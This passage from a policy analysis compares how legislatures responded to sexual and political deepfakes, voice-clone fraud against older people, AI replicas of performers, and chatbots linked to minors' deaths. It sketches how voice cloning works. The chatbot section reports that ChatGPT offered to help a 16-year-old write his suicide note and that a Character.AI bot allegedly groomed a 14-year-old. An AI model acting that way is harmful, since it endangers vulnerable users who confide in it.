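| United States | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | February 2024 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025; no right to sue over fakes by December 2026 | 15 months; 33 months and counting | Opposition in the House |

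Taiwan is the best case for the hypothesis. In October 2021 police arrested Chu Yu-chen, a YouTuber known as Xiaoyu, for making and selling pornographic deepfakes of more than 100 women. Most were entertainers and internet personalities, but the victims also included Kao, a legislator in the governing Democratic Progressive Party, and Huang Jie, a city councillor in Kaohsiung. Taiwan had no specific offence covering sexual deepfakes, so the courts convicted him under the personal data law. In March 2022 the cabinet approved a package of bills that included changes to the Criminal Code, which the legislature passed in January 2023. Making or spreading a sexual deepfake now carries up to five years in prison, or seven if done for profit.

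Kao's influence is hard to isolate because the case had enough famous victims to be a scandal without her. Six weeks after the arrest, news broke that her boyfriend had beaten her and threatened to release real intimate images, which drew attention to the other half of the same package. Two crimes against one legislator in two months probably hurried the government along, but the dates don't show how much.

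Italy took much longer to act, although the victim, Giorgia Meloni, became prime minister. In 2020 someone put her face onto pornographic videos and posted them on an American website, where they remained for months. Police traced them to a man in Sardinia and his father. Italy had no deepfake offence, so prosecutors charged defamation. Meloni claimed €100,000 in damages, which she promised to a fund for women who had suffered male violence. She took office in October 2022, but her cabinet did not approve its AI bill until April 2024, a month after the court case made international news.

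The dates in spring 2024 suggest a link, but Europe was also writing AI law then. The European Parliament had just approved the EU's AI Act, which the Italian bill accompanied. In May the EU adopted a directive on violence against women that requires every member state to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027, so Italy would have needed such a law whoever was in office. The Italian offence covers any deceptive AI fake of a person, sexual or not, that causes unjust harm, and carries one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but not if the target is a public authority attacked because of their office. That exception shows some concern for officials, but it is little evidence that such concern made Italy act faster.

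Northern Ireland did not respond quickly to the deepfake of Hunter. In April 2022, weeks before an election to the Assembly, the region's legislature, a fake pornographic video of her spread on WhatsApp. She was a candidate for the Social Democratic and Labour Party and won her seat by 14 votes, so she would have lost if the video had swayed slightly more voters. The Assembly could not pass laws for most of the next two years, because the largest unionist party refused to take part until February 2024. The Department of Justice opened a consultation on a new offence in July 2025, nearly 18 months after the Assembly returned.

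The UK Parliament makes criminal law for England and Wales, while the Assembly controls Northern Ireland's. Sharing a sexual deepfake became a crime in England and Wales in January 2024, under an act Parliament had passed the previous autumn. Northern Ireland acted later, although it had the country's best-known politician victim, Hunter. The shutdown of the Assembly explains much of the delay, but Hunter's experience did not lead it to make up the lost time afterwards.

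### South Korea's order of events

In December 2023, South Korea's National Assembly banned election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Its well-known reforms on sexual deepfakes came in September 2024. On its face, this order looks like a clear case of politicians looking after themselves.

However, the 2024 reforms strengthened an older law. The Assembly had made it a crime to create or distribute sexual deepfakes in March 2020, when South Korean pop singers were among the most frequent targets on deepfake sites and a scandal over sexual blackmail on Telegram was dominating the news. It therefore acted on sexual deepfakes more than three and a half years before it acted on fakes of its own members' speeches. Women held only about 17% of the Assembly's seats at the time, so a mostly male legislature can act on the sexual harm first.

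The 2020 law had a serious gap because prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute the fake. In August 2024 women began circulating lists of schools and universities where Telegram groups were trading fakes of students and teachers. Within about a month, the Assembly removed that requirement, criminalized possessing or watching such fakes, and raised the maximum sentence for making them from five years to seven. The victims who prompted these changes were overwhelmingly private people. No other country in this comparison moved as fast, though it helped that legislators were amending an existing law.

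Taiwan also regulated sexual deepfakes first. Its legislature added rules on deepfakes of candidates to the election laws in May 2023, four months after it passed the sexual deepfake offences. The American states are thus unusual in having started to regulate both harms in the same year, and neither Asian case suggests that politicians everywhere put election deepfakes first.

### The victims' sex and party

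Nearly all the politicians in these cases are women, while men hold most seats and most of the powerful posts in Congress. A male committee chairman probably worries much less about appearing in fake pornography than in a fake campaign speech. A narrower form of the hypothesis could therefore still be true, in which harm to lawmakers speeds up a law only when it threatens those who control the agenda. Only about one in 20 members of Congress appeared in the American Sunlight Project's count, so they would have been a small minority even if all of them had treated the subject as urgent.

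Some evidence suggests that women in Congress respond differently from men. At the news conference in January 2026, Republicans such as Nancy Mace, Anna Paulina Luna and Claudia Tenney joined Ocasio-Cortez, Lee and the progressive Democrat Rashida Tlaib, according to The African Mirror's *They sold my pain for clicks*. These members agree on little else. But the bill's two main Senate sponsors, Durbin and Graham, are men, and they got it through the Senate twice, so sex can't explain the difference between the Senate and the House.

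Party affects the legislative response to deepfakes more than it affects who is targeted. The deepfake sites targeted both Democrats and Republicans. In Taiwan and Italy, where the victim belonged to the governing party, the government introduced its own bill. Hunter and Ocasio-Cortez were in opposition and depended on their rivals for legislative time and votes. Four cases are far too few to prove a rule, and Italy's law still took five years, but this pattern is more consistent than any link between a lawmaker being a victim and quick legislation.

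The next change of control in the House would be a better test of Politico's explanation. If a Democratic majority passed the DEFIANCE Act promptly, the explanation would look correct. If the bill stalled again, the more likely cause would be objections to the lawsuits it would allow, or Democratic leaders' objections to Ocasio-Cortez.

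## Voice-clone fraud against older people

The lawmaker-harm hypothesis predicts that laws against voice-clone fraud will come late, while the theories of Wilson and of Schneider and Ingram predict that they will come quickly. The dates alone fit the lawmaker-harm hypothesis better, because states first created crimes aimed at this kind of fraud more than four years after the first known attempt on a family. But fraud was already illegal, which may be the only reason for the delay.

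### How the scam works

Voice cloning uses AI to copy a person's voice from a short recording, so that the copy will speak any words the user chooses. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), a typical system runs three neural networks in sequence:

1. An encoder analyses the recording, often taken from a video on social media, and extracts the voice's tone, accent and speech patterns.
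2. A text-to-speech network uses those characteristics to generate speech for whatever text the scammer supplies.
3. A vocoder converts the result into a sound wave that can play down a phone line.

A few seconds of audio can be enough to clone a voice because the networks have already learned how speech works in general from many other speakers. The recording only has to supply what is particular to one person's voice.

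The family-emergency scam is older than voice cloning. A caller pretends to be a relative who has crashed a car, or been arrested or kidnapped, and needs money at once. Scammers used to rely on a bad line and a frightened listener, but now they can also clone the relative's voice. Someone posing as a lawyer may then take over to arrange payment, so the cloned voice has to convince the listener for only a few sentences.

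Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida, received such a call from someone posing as her daughter. The caller was crying and described a car accident and legal trouble. Brightwell gave more than $15,000 in cash to a courier who came to her home, thinking it was for bail. She realised she had been cheated only when she spoke to her real daughter. The crying probably helped the scammer, since distress changes anyone's voice and hides flaws in a copy. The FBI advises families to agree on a code word, which works no matter how good the copy is.

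### How much people lose

In April 2026 the FBI published separate figures for AI-related scams for the first time (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). It received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime. Older people accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, the lobbying group for older Americans.

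People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to all internet crime in 2025, up from $4.8 billion in 2024. They reported $352 million in AI-related losses in 2025, which would account for only about an eighth of the increase even if they had no such losses in 2024.

Scams using cloned voices of relatives probably account for a small part of the AI-related losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and all other AI-related crime for the remaining $261 million. Investment scams more often use fake endorsements than relatives' cloned voices. Steve Beauchamp, also 82, lost more than $690,000, over 40 times what Brightwell lost, after watching a deepfake of Elon Musk promoting an investment.

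These figures could be too high or too low. The FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI, as PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* noted. A victim who never suspects a clone won't mention one, and the FBI warned that its count might be too low. But a victim may also blame AI for a good human impersonator, or complain about a fraudulent "AI trading" scheme that used no AI. Few people record their phone calls, so investigators often can't check whether a call used AI.

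Most victims also don't report fraud, because they are embarrassed or confused or believe nobody can help. The Senate committee's staff cited an FTC estimate that older people's true losses in 2024 might have been as high as $81.5 billion, compared with $2.4 billion reported. They left out the low end of the estimate, which was $10.1 billion according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The high end is eight times the low end, so the estimate depends mostly on assumptions about people who never reported their losses.

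Surveys don't provide reliable figures either. One by Hiya, which sells call-protection software, found that 26% of UK residents had received a deepfake voice call in the previous year, and that 35% of those had lost money. That would mean about one resident in eleven lost money to such calls in a year, which is hard to believe. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether a voice was fake.

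It is unclear whether older people fall for scams more often than younger people. In *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, Bagdoyan (2026) cited a Justice Department study in which people over and under 60 experienced fraud at the same rate. Older victims tend to lose more money and are less likely to report the fraud. Bagdoyan also told Congress that the government had no overall estimate of scam losses or common definition of a scam.

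### From the first cases to the first warnings

A company was the victim in the first widely reported case. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent about €220,000 to a supposed supplier after a phone call in what he took to be the voice of his boss at the German parent company.

The lawyer Matthew Ferraro told the Senate Aging Committee that the earliest case he knows of voice-clone fraud against a family was in February 2020 (*Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, 2026). A Pennsylvania attorney heard what he believed was his son asking for $9,000 in bail money. He was close to wiring it when his real son called.

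Officials began warning the public in earnest in 2023. The FTC published an article about voice clones that March. In June Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, told a Senate panel about a call in which she heard what sounded like her daughter and a man demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe. In July the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told a House committee that AI was making fraud worse.

LexisNexis reviewed that year's state bills on deepfakes and found that most dealt with pornography and several with elections or advertising. Only one, in New Jersey, was aimed specifically at AI fraud. Its sponsor, Doug Steinhardt, wanted to extend the state's identity theft law to cover impersonation with AI.

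### The FCC ruling and the Biden robocall

The FCC took the first binding federal action, which is the best evidence in this area that harm to a politician speeds up regulation. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, callers generally need a person's consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that this rule covers AI-generated voices, a conclusion it had been moving towards for months.

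| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2023 | The FCC opens an inquiry into AI and robocalls, and suggests that the 1991 Act already covers voice cloning |
| January 16, 2024 | Attorneys general of 26 states urge the FCC to confirm this |
| January 21, 2024 | Robocalls in a copy of President Biden's voice tell New Hampshire voters to skip the primary |
| About a week later | The FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposes the ruling |
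| February 2, 2024 | The commissioners adopt it unanimously |
| February 8, 2024 | The FCC publishes it, with immediate effect |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), a law firm's note, said the chair's proposal seemed to respond to both the robocall and the attorneys general. But the robocall had little effect on what the ruling required. The FCC had stated its view in November, the attorneys general had written five days before the call, no commenter objected, and lawyers writing on JD Supra weren't surprised by the outcome. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) mentions the robocall only in a footnote, next to a news story about scammers who copy the voices of loved ones. The ruling's main example is a family member who seems to need help.

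The robocall probably affected the timing. Twelve days is very fast for a federal regulator, and Commissioner Geoffrey Starks put the fake Biden call first when he listed recent abuses in his statement. Without the call, the FCC would probably have issued much the same ruling some weeks or months later. This modestly supports the lawmaker-harm hypothesis.

The ruling still lets a business use an AI-generated voice in robocalls if it has consent and identifies itself, although the FCC's press release announced that it had made such voices illegal. State attorneys general gained a clearer way to sue, since they need to prove only that the caller used an artificial voice without consent, not that the caller committed fraud. But criminals who already risk prison for fraud have little reason to follow the consent rule.

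The FCC didn't need the ruling even to punish the fake Biden call. It fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million under a separate law against falsifying caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state charges in June 2025.

### The FTC rule and the state crimes

An FTC rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect in April 2024. It lets the FTC go straight to court for refunds and penalties. In February 2024 the agency had proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover a scammer posing as a grandchild. In July 2026 Ferraro still called the extension a proposal.

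The rule covers scammers who pose as government officers but not those who pose as somebody's grandson because it was aimed at the largest existing problem. Officials benefited incidentally, though the gap looks like favouritism towards them. The FTC started work on the original rule in 2021, when few people were worrying about cloned voices and impostors posing as tax officials and banks were already a very common kind of fraud. In 2025, it received more than a million reports of impostor scams, with losses of over $3.5 billion.

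The states started late. The table compares four laws that make it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud.

| State | Signed | Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Summer 2024 | Making or sharing a deepfake of an identifiable person to extort, defame or cause financial or other harm | 7 years |
| Virginia | March 2025 | Using synthetic content to commit a crime involving fraud | 12 months |
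| New Jersey | April 2025 | Making a deepfake to further another crime | 5 years |
| Pennsylvania | July 2025 | Making a fake voice, image or video to defraud or injure | 7 years |

MultiState's *States Rush to Criminalize AI-Powered Fraud* (April 2025) named the first three states to pass laws against AI-powered fraud and found bills in twelve others. Virginia's law could not take effect unless the legislature passed it again in 2026. Far more states had laws on sexual or election deepfakes by April 2025, even if the fraud count includes states such as Utah, which had only declared that using AI is no defence to a consumer-protection claim.

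Only Pennsylvania's law was promoted mainly as protection for older people. *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law, Protecting Pennsylvanians from AI Scams*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, gave the example of a faked grandchild's voice and reported that the state had received nearly 18,500 complaints of financial exploitation of older adults in a year. A high school student who was a victim of sexual deepfakes supported New Jersey's law. New Jersey's governor first returned the bill over constitutional concerns, and legislators narrowed it.

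The lawmaker-harm hypothesis does not easily explain the contrast with sexual deepfakes, because the typical victims of both harms are private people. The legal template explanation accounts for it better. A state without a law on fake nudes often had no good charge to bring, so legislators had a gap to fill, but every state could already bring theft charges against a man who tricked a grandmother out of $15,000.

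### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress sympathise with older fraud victims but have passed little legislation on cloned voices. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the AI Scam Prevention Act on December 16, 2025. According to Congress.wiki, it would ban using AI to impersonate an agency, a business, an official or a private individual with intent to defraud, or knowingly helping someone else to do so. Callers who used AI would have to disclose it, and the FTC would have to pass complaints to law enforcement immediately. The tracker shows no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced.

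The GUARD Act (Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception) has gone further, passing the House on September 15, 2026. An unrelated bill with the same short name concerns chatbots and children. The seniors' bill would let police use money from five existing federal grant programmes to investigate financial fraud, including by hiring analysts, training officers and buying software that traces stolen cryptocurrency (Reddick, 2026, *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools*). It addresses a common complaint from victims that their cases are too small for federal agents and too complicated for local police.

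According to Schoeff (2026), in *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud*, it was unclear in mid-November whether the Senate would act before the end of the year. Katie Britt and Kirsten Gillibrand are the bill's lead Senate sponsors. On November 18, Britt introduced a separate bill to create a White House office that would coordinate work against scams.

That same day the Senate unanimously approved a different bill, which lets mutual funds delay a withdrawal when they reasonably suspect that someone is exploiting an older or disabled investor. Almazora (2026), in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, notes that the House passed a nearly identical bill by 419 votes to 0 in 2023, but it died in the Senate. Senate approval took three more years because, as with the DEFIANCE Act, a lack of organised opponents did not guarantee the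 bill time on the calendar.

### Clones of officials

Impostors have also used cloned voices to target people in power. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the questions turned to the coming American election and ended the call.

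In May 2025, news broke that someone had been impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some of them heard what sounded like her voice. About a month later, an impostor using an AI copy of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice contacted at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

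Lawmakers were targets in all three cases, so the hypothesis predicts a fast response. The FBI and the State Department issued warnings quickly. In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced a bill that would increase penalties for AI fraud in general and create a new offence of using AI to impersonate federal officials. Klobuchar's bill came three weeks later and treats officials and private people alike. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, by July 2026 no federal law specifically prohibited making a voice clone for fraud.

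The seniors' GUARD Act, which has no special provision for officials, made more progress than either. The comparison is not quite fair, because the GUARD Act only loosens the rules on grants, while Klobuchar's bill would require disclosures from every business that makes calls with AI. Impersonating a federal officer was also already a federal crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, so Congress had no urgent need to create another. Still, the cases of Cardin, Wiles and Rubio do not support the hypothesis. The New Hampshire robocall remains the only clone of a politician that plausibly sped up a federal rule on voice cloning, and that rule was already nearly finished.

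### Missing law or missing enforcement?

Ferraro told senators that "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI". Federal wire fraud law applies whatever tool the fraudster uses and carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison, far more than any of the four state crimes. The Senate committee's staff replied that Congress did not design the wire fraud statutes for AI, and recommended the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorised digital replicas. The bill would add a right to sue and make some platforms liable, which could matter, but the older statutes seem sufficient for prosecuting scammers.

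Finding the scammer is much harder. Many scammers work from call centres abroad. Bagdoyan reported that at least 13 federal agencies work on scams, largely independently and without a common strategy. The GAO recommended in April 2025 that the FBI lead one, and the FBI agreed. Some effective measures don't require a new criminal offence. An FBI programme that looks for people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams had warned more than 8,100 of them by the end of 2025, and 77% had not known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the programme saved them $511 million.

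Australia opened a national anti-scam centre in July 2023. Its government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses between 2022 and 2023, but the centre can't have caused all of that fall because it wasn't open for the first half of 2023.

Foreign call centres are only part of the explanation. The courier who took Brightwell's money came to her door, and local police could in principle have caught him. Cases like hers are the best argument for the GUARD Act's grants, but a weaker one for new offences, which do little for a police department with no trained fraud investigators.

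Law could do more by placing duties on the companies whose services scammers use. Britain has required banks to reimburse many victims of fraudulent transfers since October 2024, which gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, reported that participants at the Senate hearing in July 2026 suggested that banks intervene in large withdrawals and that phone companies disclose where calls come from.

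Congress has preferred to leave such steps optional. The mutual fund bill allows firms to hold a suspicious withdrawal but doesn't require it, and the fund industry lobbied for the bill. If Congress tried to make banks, phone companies or the makers of voice-cloning tools pay for victims' losses, it would face organised opposition, which fraud bills have not met so far.

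## Performers' voices and likenesses

Famous performers have money, publicity and strong unions, but few hold office, so their case helps show whether legislatures favour powerful people in general or only themselves. Tennessee passed a law on cloned voices 11 months after an AI imitation of two stars became a hit. Congress has been considering a similar law since 2023 but has not passed it.

### A fake song and Tennessee's law

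In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that used AI copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew millions of plays within days. Universal Music Group, the record company behind both singers, got the large streaming services to remove it, but had little law on its side. Federal copyright protects a particular recording but allows anyone to make a new one that imitates it, so it doesn't protect the sound of a voice. YouTube said it had removed the song because it sampled a producer's spoken tag from a real recording, which the song's creator could have left out.

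That July, Hollywood's actors began a strike that lasted 118 days, partly because they feared studios would scan them once and reuse the copies without paying again. The contract that ended it required studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to pay for it. But the contract bound only the studios that signed it, so it did not protect actors from strangers using voice-cloning apps.

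Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, proposed the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) in January 2024. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and he signed it on March 21. The act built on a 1984 law on the use of people's names, photographs and likenesses, which the state had passed after a dispute over who controlled Elvis Presley's image after his death. The new act added the voice, including a simulated one, and let people sue the makers of tools whose main purpose is to copy someone without permission. It also protects record companies that have contracts with artists (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Music is one of Nashville's main industries, and few businesses in the state make money from cloning singers.

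The lag is 11 months only if counted from the Drake song. In 2021 a Canadian voice actor, Bev Standing, sued TikTok, alleging that the app's synthetic narrator used recordings she had made for another client. They settled, and no legislature paid much attention. Counted from her lawsuit, the lag is almost three years, which suggests that the stars' fame mattered. But New York had already restricted digital replicas of dead performers in November 2020, although a producer could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer.

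Other states followed Tennessee with different kinds of laws. In August 2024 Illinois extended its publicity law to digital replicas and restricted contracts that let an employer replace a performer with one. California passed two laws that September, one on such contracts and the other on replicas of dead celebrities. Arkansas, which has no music business comparable to Nashville's, added AI copies to its publicity law in early 2025. In December 2025 New York required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers".

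California provides some of the better evidence for the lawmaker-harm hypothesis. On the day Governor Newsom signed the two performers' laws, he also signed AB 2655, which imposed duties on platforms that carry fakes of candidates. Neither performers' law required platforms to remove anything. However, the actors' union had been fighting studios, so it may simply have cared most about contracts.

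### What older publicity rights left out

Most states already had some version of the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, mainly in advertising and merchandise. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. If the imitator had released a song of her own in the same voice, Midler would have had a much weaker case, because the First Amendment protects songs and films more strongly than advertisements.

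Publicity rights also vary from state to state. Some states protect only people whose identity has commercial value, and some don't pass the rights on to heirs. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 shields platforms from these claims. The law has an exception for intellectual property, but one court has read it to cover only federal law. A singer with a good case under the ELVIS Act therefore can't be sure of winning against the platform that carries the fake.

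The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version the Judiciary Committee approved, would give every person, famous or not, a national right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It covers replicas that are computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person. The right would apply to songs and films as well as advertisements. The bill would count as an intellectual property law so that Section 230 does not protect platforms from claims under it.

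### How the NO FAKES Act would work

The bill would make the new right a form of property that its owner could license but not sell. A licence could last ten years at most, and the signed agreement would have to describe the intended uses. A child's licence could last five years at most and would need a court's approval. These rules would not apply where a union contract already covers replicas, so the actors' 2023 settlement would stay in place.

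A person's heirs would hold the right for ten years after the death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they were still publicly using the voice or likeness. The committee added that having a recording or film on sale counts as such use, so a famous singer's heirs could keep renewing with little effort, while most other families would lose the right after ten years.

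It would be unlawful to make an unauthorised replica available to the public, or to distribute a product designed or marketed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. A general-purpose AI model that can imitate a singer would normally not count as such a product, and its developer would not be liable for what users publish.

A person who found a fake could send the platform a signed notice, and the platform would have to remove the fake as soon as technically and practically feasible, a looser standard than the 48 hours in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Sites built on users' uploads would also have to remove later copies whose digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file, matches the original. A platform that met these duties would owe nothing. The table shows the minimum a successful plaintiff could collect from those who did not comply. A plaintiff who proved larger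 losses could claim those instead, plus the defendant's profits.

| Who published or hosted the replica | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other organisation | $25,000 per work |

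A careless platform would reach the $750,000 limit after only 150 displays of one fake song.

The exceptions cover news and sports coverage, documentaries and biographical works, commentary, satire and parody, and fleeting uses. A documentary loses its exception if it gives the false impression that the person took part, and no exception applies to sexually explicit material. As in the DEFIANCE Act, labelling the replica as AI-made is not a defence.

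Record companies with exclusive contracts could sue over replicas of their artists, but film studios would get no equivalent right over actors. The labels therefore gain the most from the bill after the performers, though its sponsors tend to describe it in more general terms. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced the latest version in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), which quotes the Tennessee Republican on "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists. That emphasis is what Schneider and Ingram's theory would predict, but it is also accurate, since a schoolteacher could use the same procedure as Drake.

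### Three years in Congress

Senators published a first draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023, six months after the fake Drake song, and introduced the bill in July 2024. They reintroduced it in April 2025 and again, with revisions, on May 20, 2026. The law firm Manatt wrote in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* that new backing from media and technology companies might give this version its best chance yet. The lead sponsor, Chris Coons of Delaware, had eight Republican and seven Democratic co-sponsors, including both of Tennessee's senators.

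The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026, with no recorded opposition. Supporters included the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, whose open letter drew 16,000 signatures, according to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. TikTok and YouTube also supported it. The bill has advantages for large platforms, since a company that removes material when notified would know it was safe from liability. Smaller platforms would find the fingerprinting duty harder to afford.

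NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, opposed the bill. Its vice-president, Amy Bos, said it would push platforms to remove lawful material while failing to provide a uniform national standard. The bill would indeed leave differences between states. It would override state laws on replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on January 2, 2025, and it would leave alone all state laws on sexual or election-related replicas. The ELVIS Act and the election deepfake laws would survive, but the bill could override parts of later state laws on performers' replicas.

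On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz objected. Coons complained that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had let the bill out of committee in June, and he told Blackburn he was happy to work with her.

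Some of the delay came from a dispute over preempting state AI laws. Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, had been negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine the NO FAKES Act with children's online safety rules and limits on state AI laws. Over the summer, Cruz told President Trump that the package could not realistically pass the Senate. The two senators had been at odds since 2025, when a deal to block state AI laws for five years collapsed.

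The full Senate had still not voted on the NO FAKES Act in early December. In a New York Times essay on November 21, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, urged Congress to pass it (Galindo 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). Like the DEFIANCE Act, the bill will expire in January unless it passes.

### The free-speech dispute

Four members of the Judiciary Committee raised concerns about the bill in June but let it through. Mike Lee of Utah warned against inadvertently chilling speech, and Cruz and Eric Schmitt of Missouri also raised the First Amendment. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the revised bill was much better but wanted its duties better tailored to streaming services, game developers and small platforms. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that the senators believed they could resolve these concerns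 before a floor vote. Three months later, Cruz asked whether the law could apply to AI videos like those Trump shares on social media, or to satire by The Onion.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected more broadly. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argued that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship and fail to address the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

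Coons called the bill a "real compromise", and sponsors point to its exceptions and to the procedure for contesting a removal. They have also made concessions in the committee's version, which exempts purely coincidental resemblance to someone who isn't famous and excludes what players create inside video games. Blackburn told the Senate that the bill threatened no one's speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline.

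Blackburn's answer doesn't address the objection that cautious platforms will delete lawful parodies. A satirist would probably win in court under the exceptions, but the platform decides first, and it has the same incentive to delete as under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. To contest the removal, the satirist would have to give a name and address, sign in front of a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, a particular burden for anyone who posts anonymously. The platform could still decline to restore the video, and if it agreed, it would have to wait at least 14 days, which is a long delay for a joke about the news.

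Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill would penalise false requests. Someone who knowingly misrepresented a lawful video as an unauthorised replica would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the bill's exceptions in good faith would count as knowing misrepresentation. Sponsors could answer much of the remaining criticism, with little harm to performers, by dropping the notary requirement and making platforms restore material when nobody sues.

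### Organised performers and organised opponents

In Tennessee, a few businesses and their artists stood to gain a great deal, and hardly anyone in the state had a reason to object. Wilson would call this client politics, and his theory predicts the law's quick passage. In Congress, the performers met other organised interests, including internet companies and free-speech groups, which have influence there that they lack in Nashville. Wilson called a contest between organised sides interest-group politics. It usually leads to slow bargaining, which fits the revisions to the NO FAKES Act.

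Opposition explains only part of the delay, since the DEFIANCE Act has stalled in the House with no organised opponents. Congress also had no federal publicity law to amend, whereas Tennessee could add a word and a few clauses to its 1984 statute. Arkansas's quick action suggests a template can be enough without a large local industry.

Fame alone did little to win legal protection for the actresses in the first sexual deepfakes, and no industry stood to lose money from the fakes. The Drake song humiliated nobody, but it led to a state law in less than a year. It threatened a record company's income, and the record industry had lobbyists and a home state that valued it.

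The federal bill is also evidence against the narrower claim about lawmakers. Because it protects everyone, a senator could use it to demand the removal of a fake speech, a remedy Congress has never managed to give candidates. Even so, the bill has not reached a vote. Cruz's question about Trump's videos suggests some senators worry at least as much about what politicians post as about what others post of them.

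## Chatbots and minors

New York passed a law on chatbots about seven months after the first death of a minor linked to one became public, and eleven other states had followed by September 2026. The lawmaker-harm hypothesis and Wilson's theory both predict slower action, because children can't vote or give money to campaigns and the companies whose chatbots they use are rich and well organised. Wilson's theory better explains what the laws contain, because technology companies helped to draft many of them.

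### The deaths and the first laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for creating AI characters and talking to them. His parents allege that the chatbot exploited and sexually groomed him. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which offered to help write his suicide note, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

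| Date | Harm or publicity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Setzer dies | |
| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI | |
| April 2025 | Raine dies | |
| May 2025 | | New York enacts its first companion-chatbot law |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | |
| September 2025 | Garcia and Raine's parents testify in the Senate | |
| October 2025 | | California enacts SB 243; senators introduce the chatbot GUARD Act |
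| January 2026 | Character.AI settles several families' lawsuits | |
| April 2026 | | The Senate Judiciary Committee approves the GUARD Act |
| June 2026 | | Florida sues OpenAI; the House passes a children's online safety package |
| October 2026 | | Eight more states sue OpenAI; New York enacts a stricter law |

New York's law came 15 months after Setzer's death and seven months after his mother sued. The lag is slightly longer if measured from the death of Juliana Montoya of Colorado, who started using Character.AI at 13 and died in November 2023, but her case became widely known only after New York had acted. On any of these dates, legislators moved much faster than they did on voice-clone fraud.

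New York's first law required companies to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours in a long one, that they were not talking to a human. It also required a procedure for users who mention suicide. California's SB 243 added protections for minors and a right to sue. On the day Governor Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill the legislature had passed, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms.

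### How many states have acted

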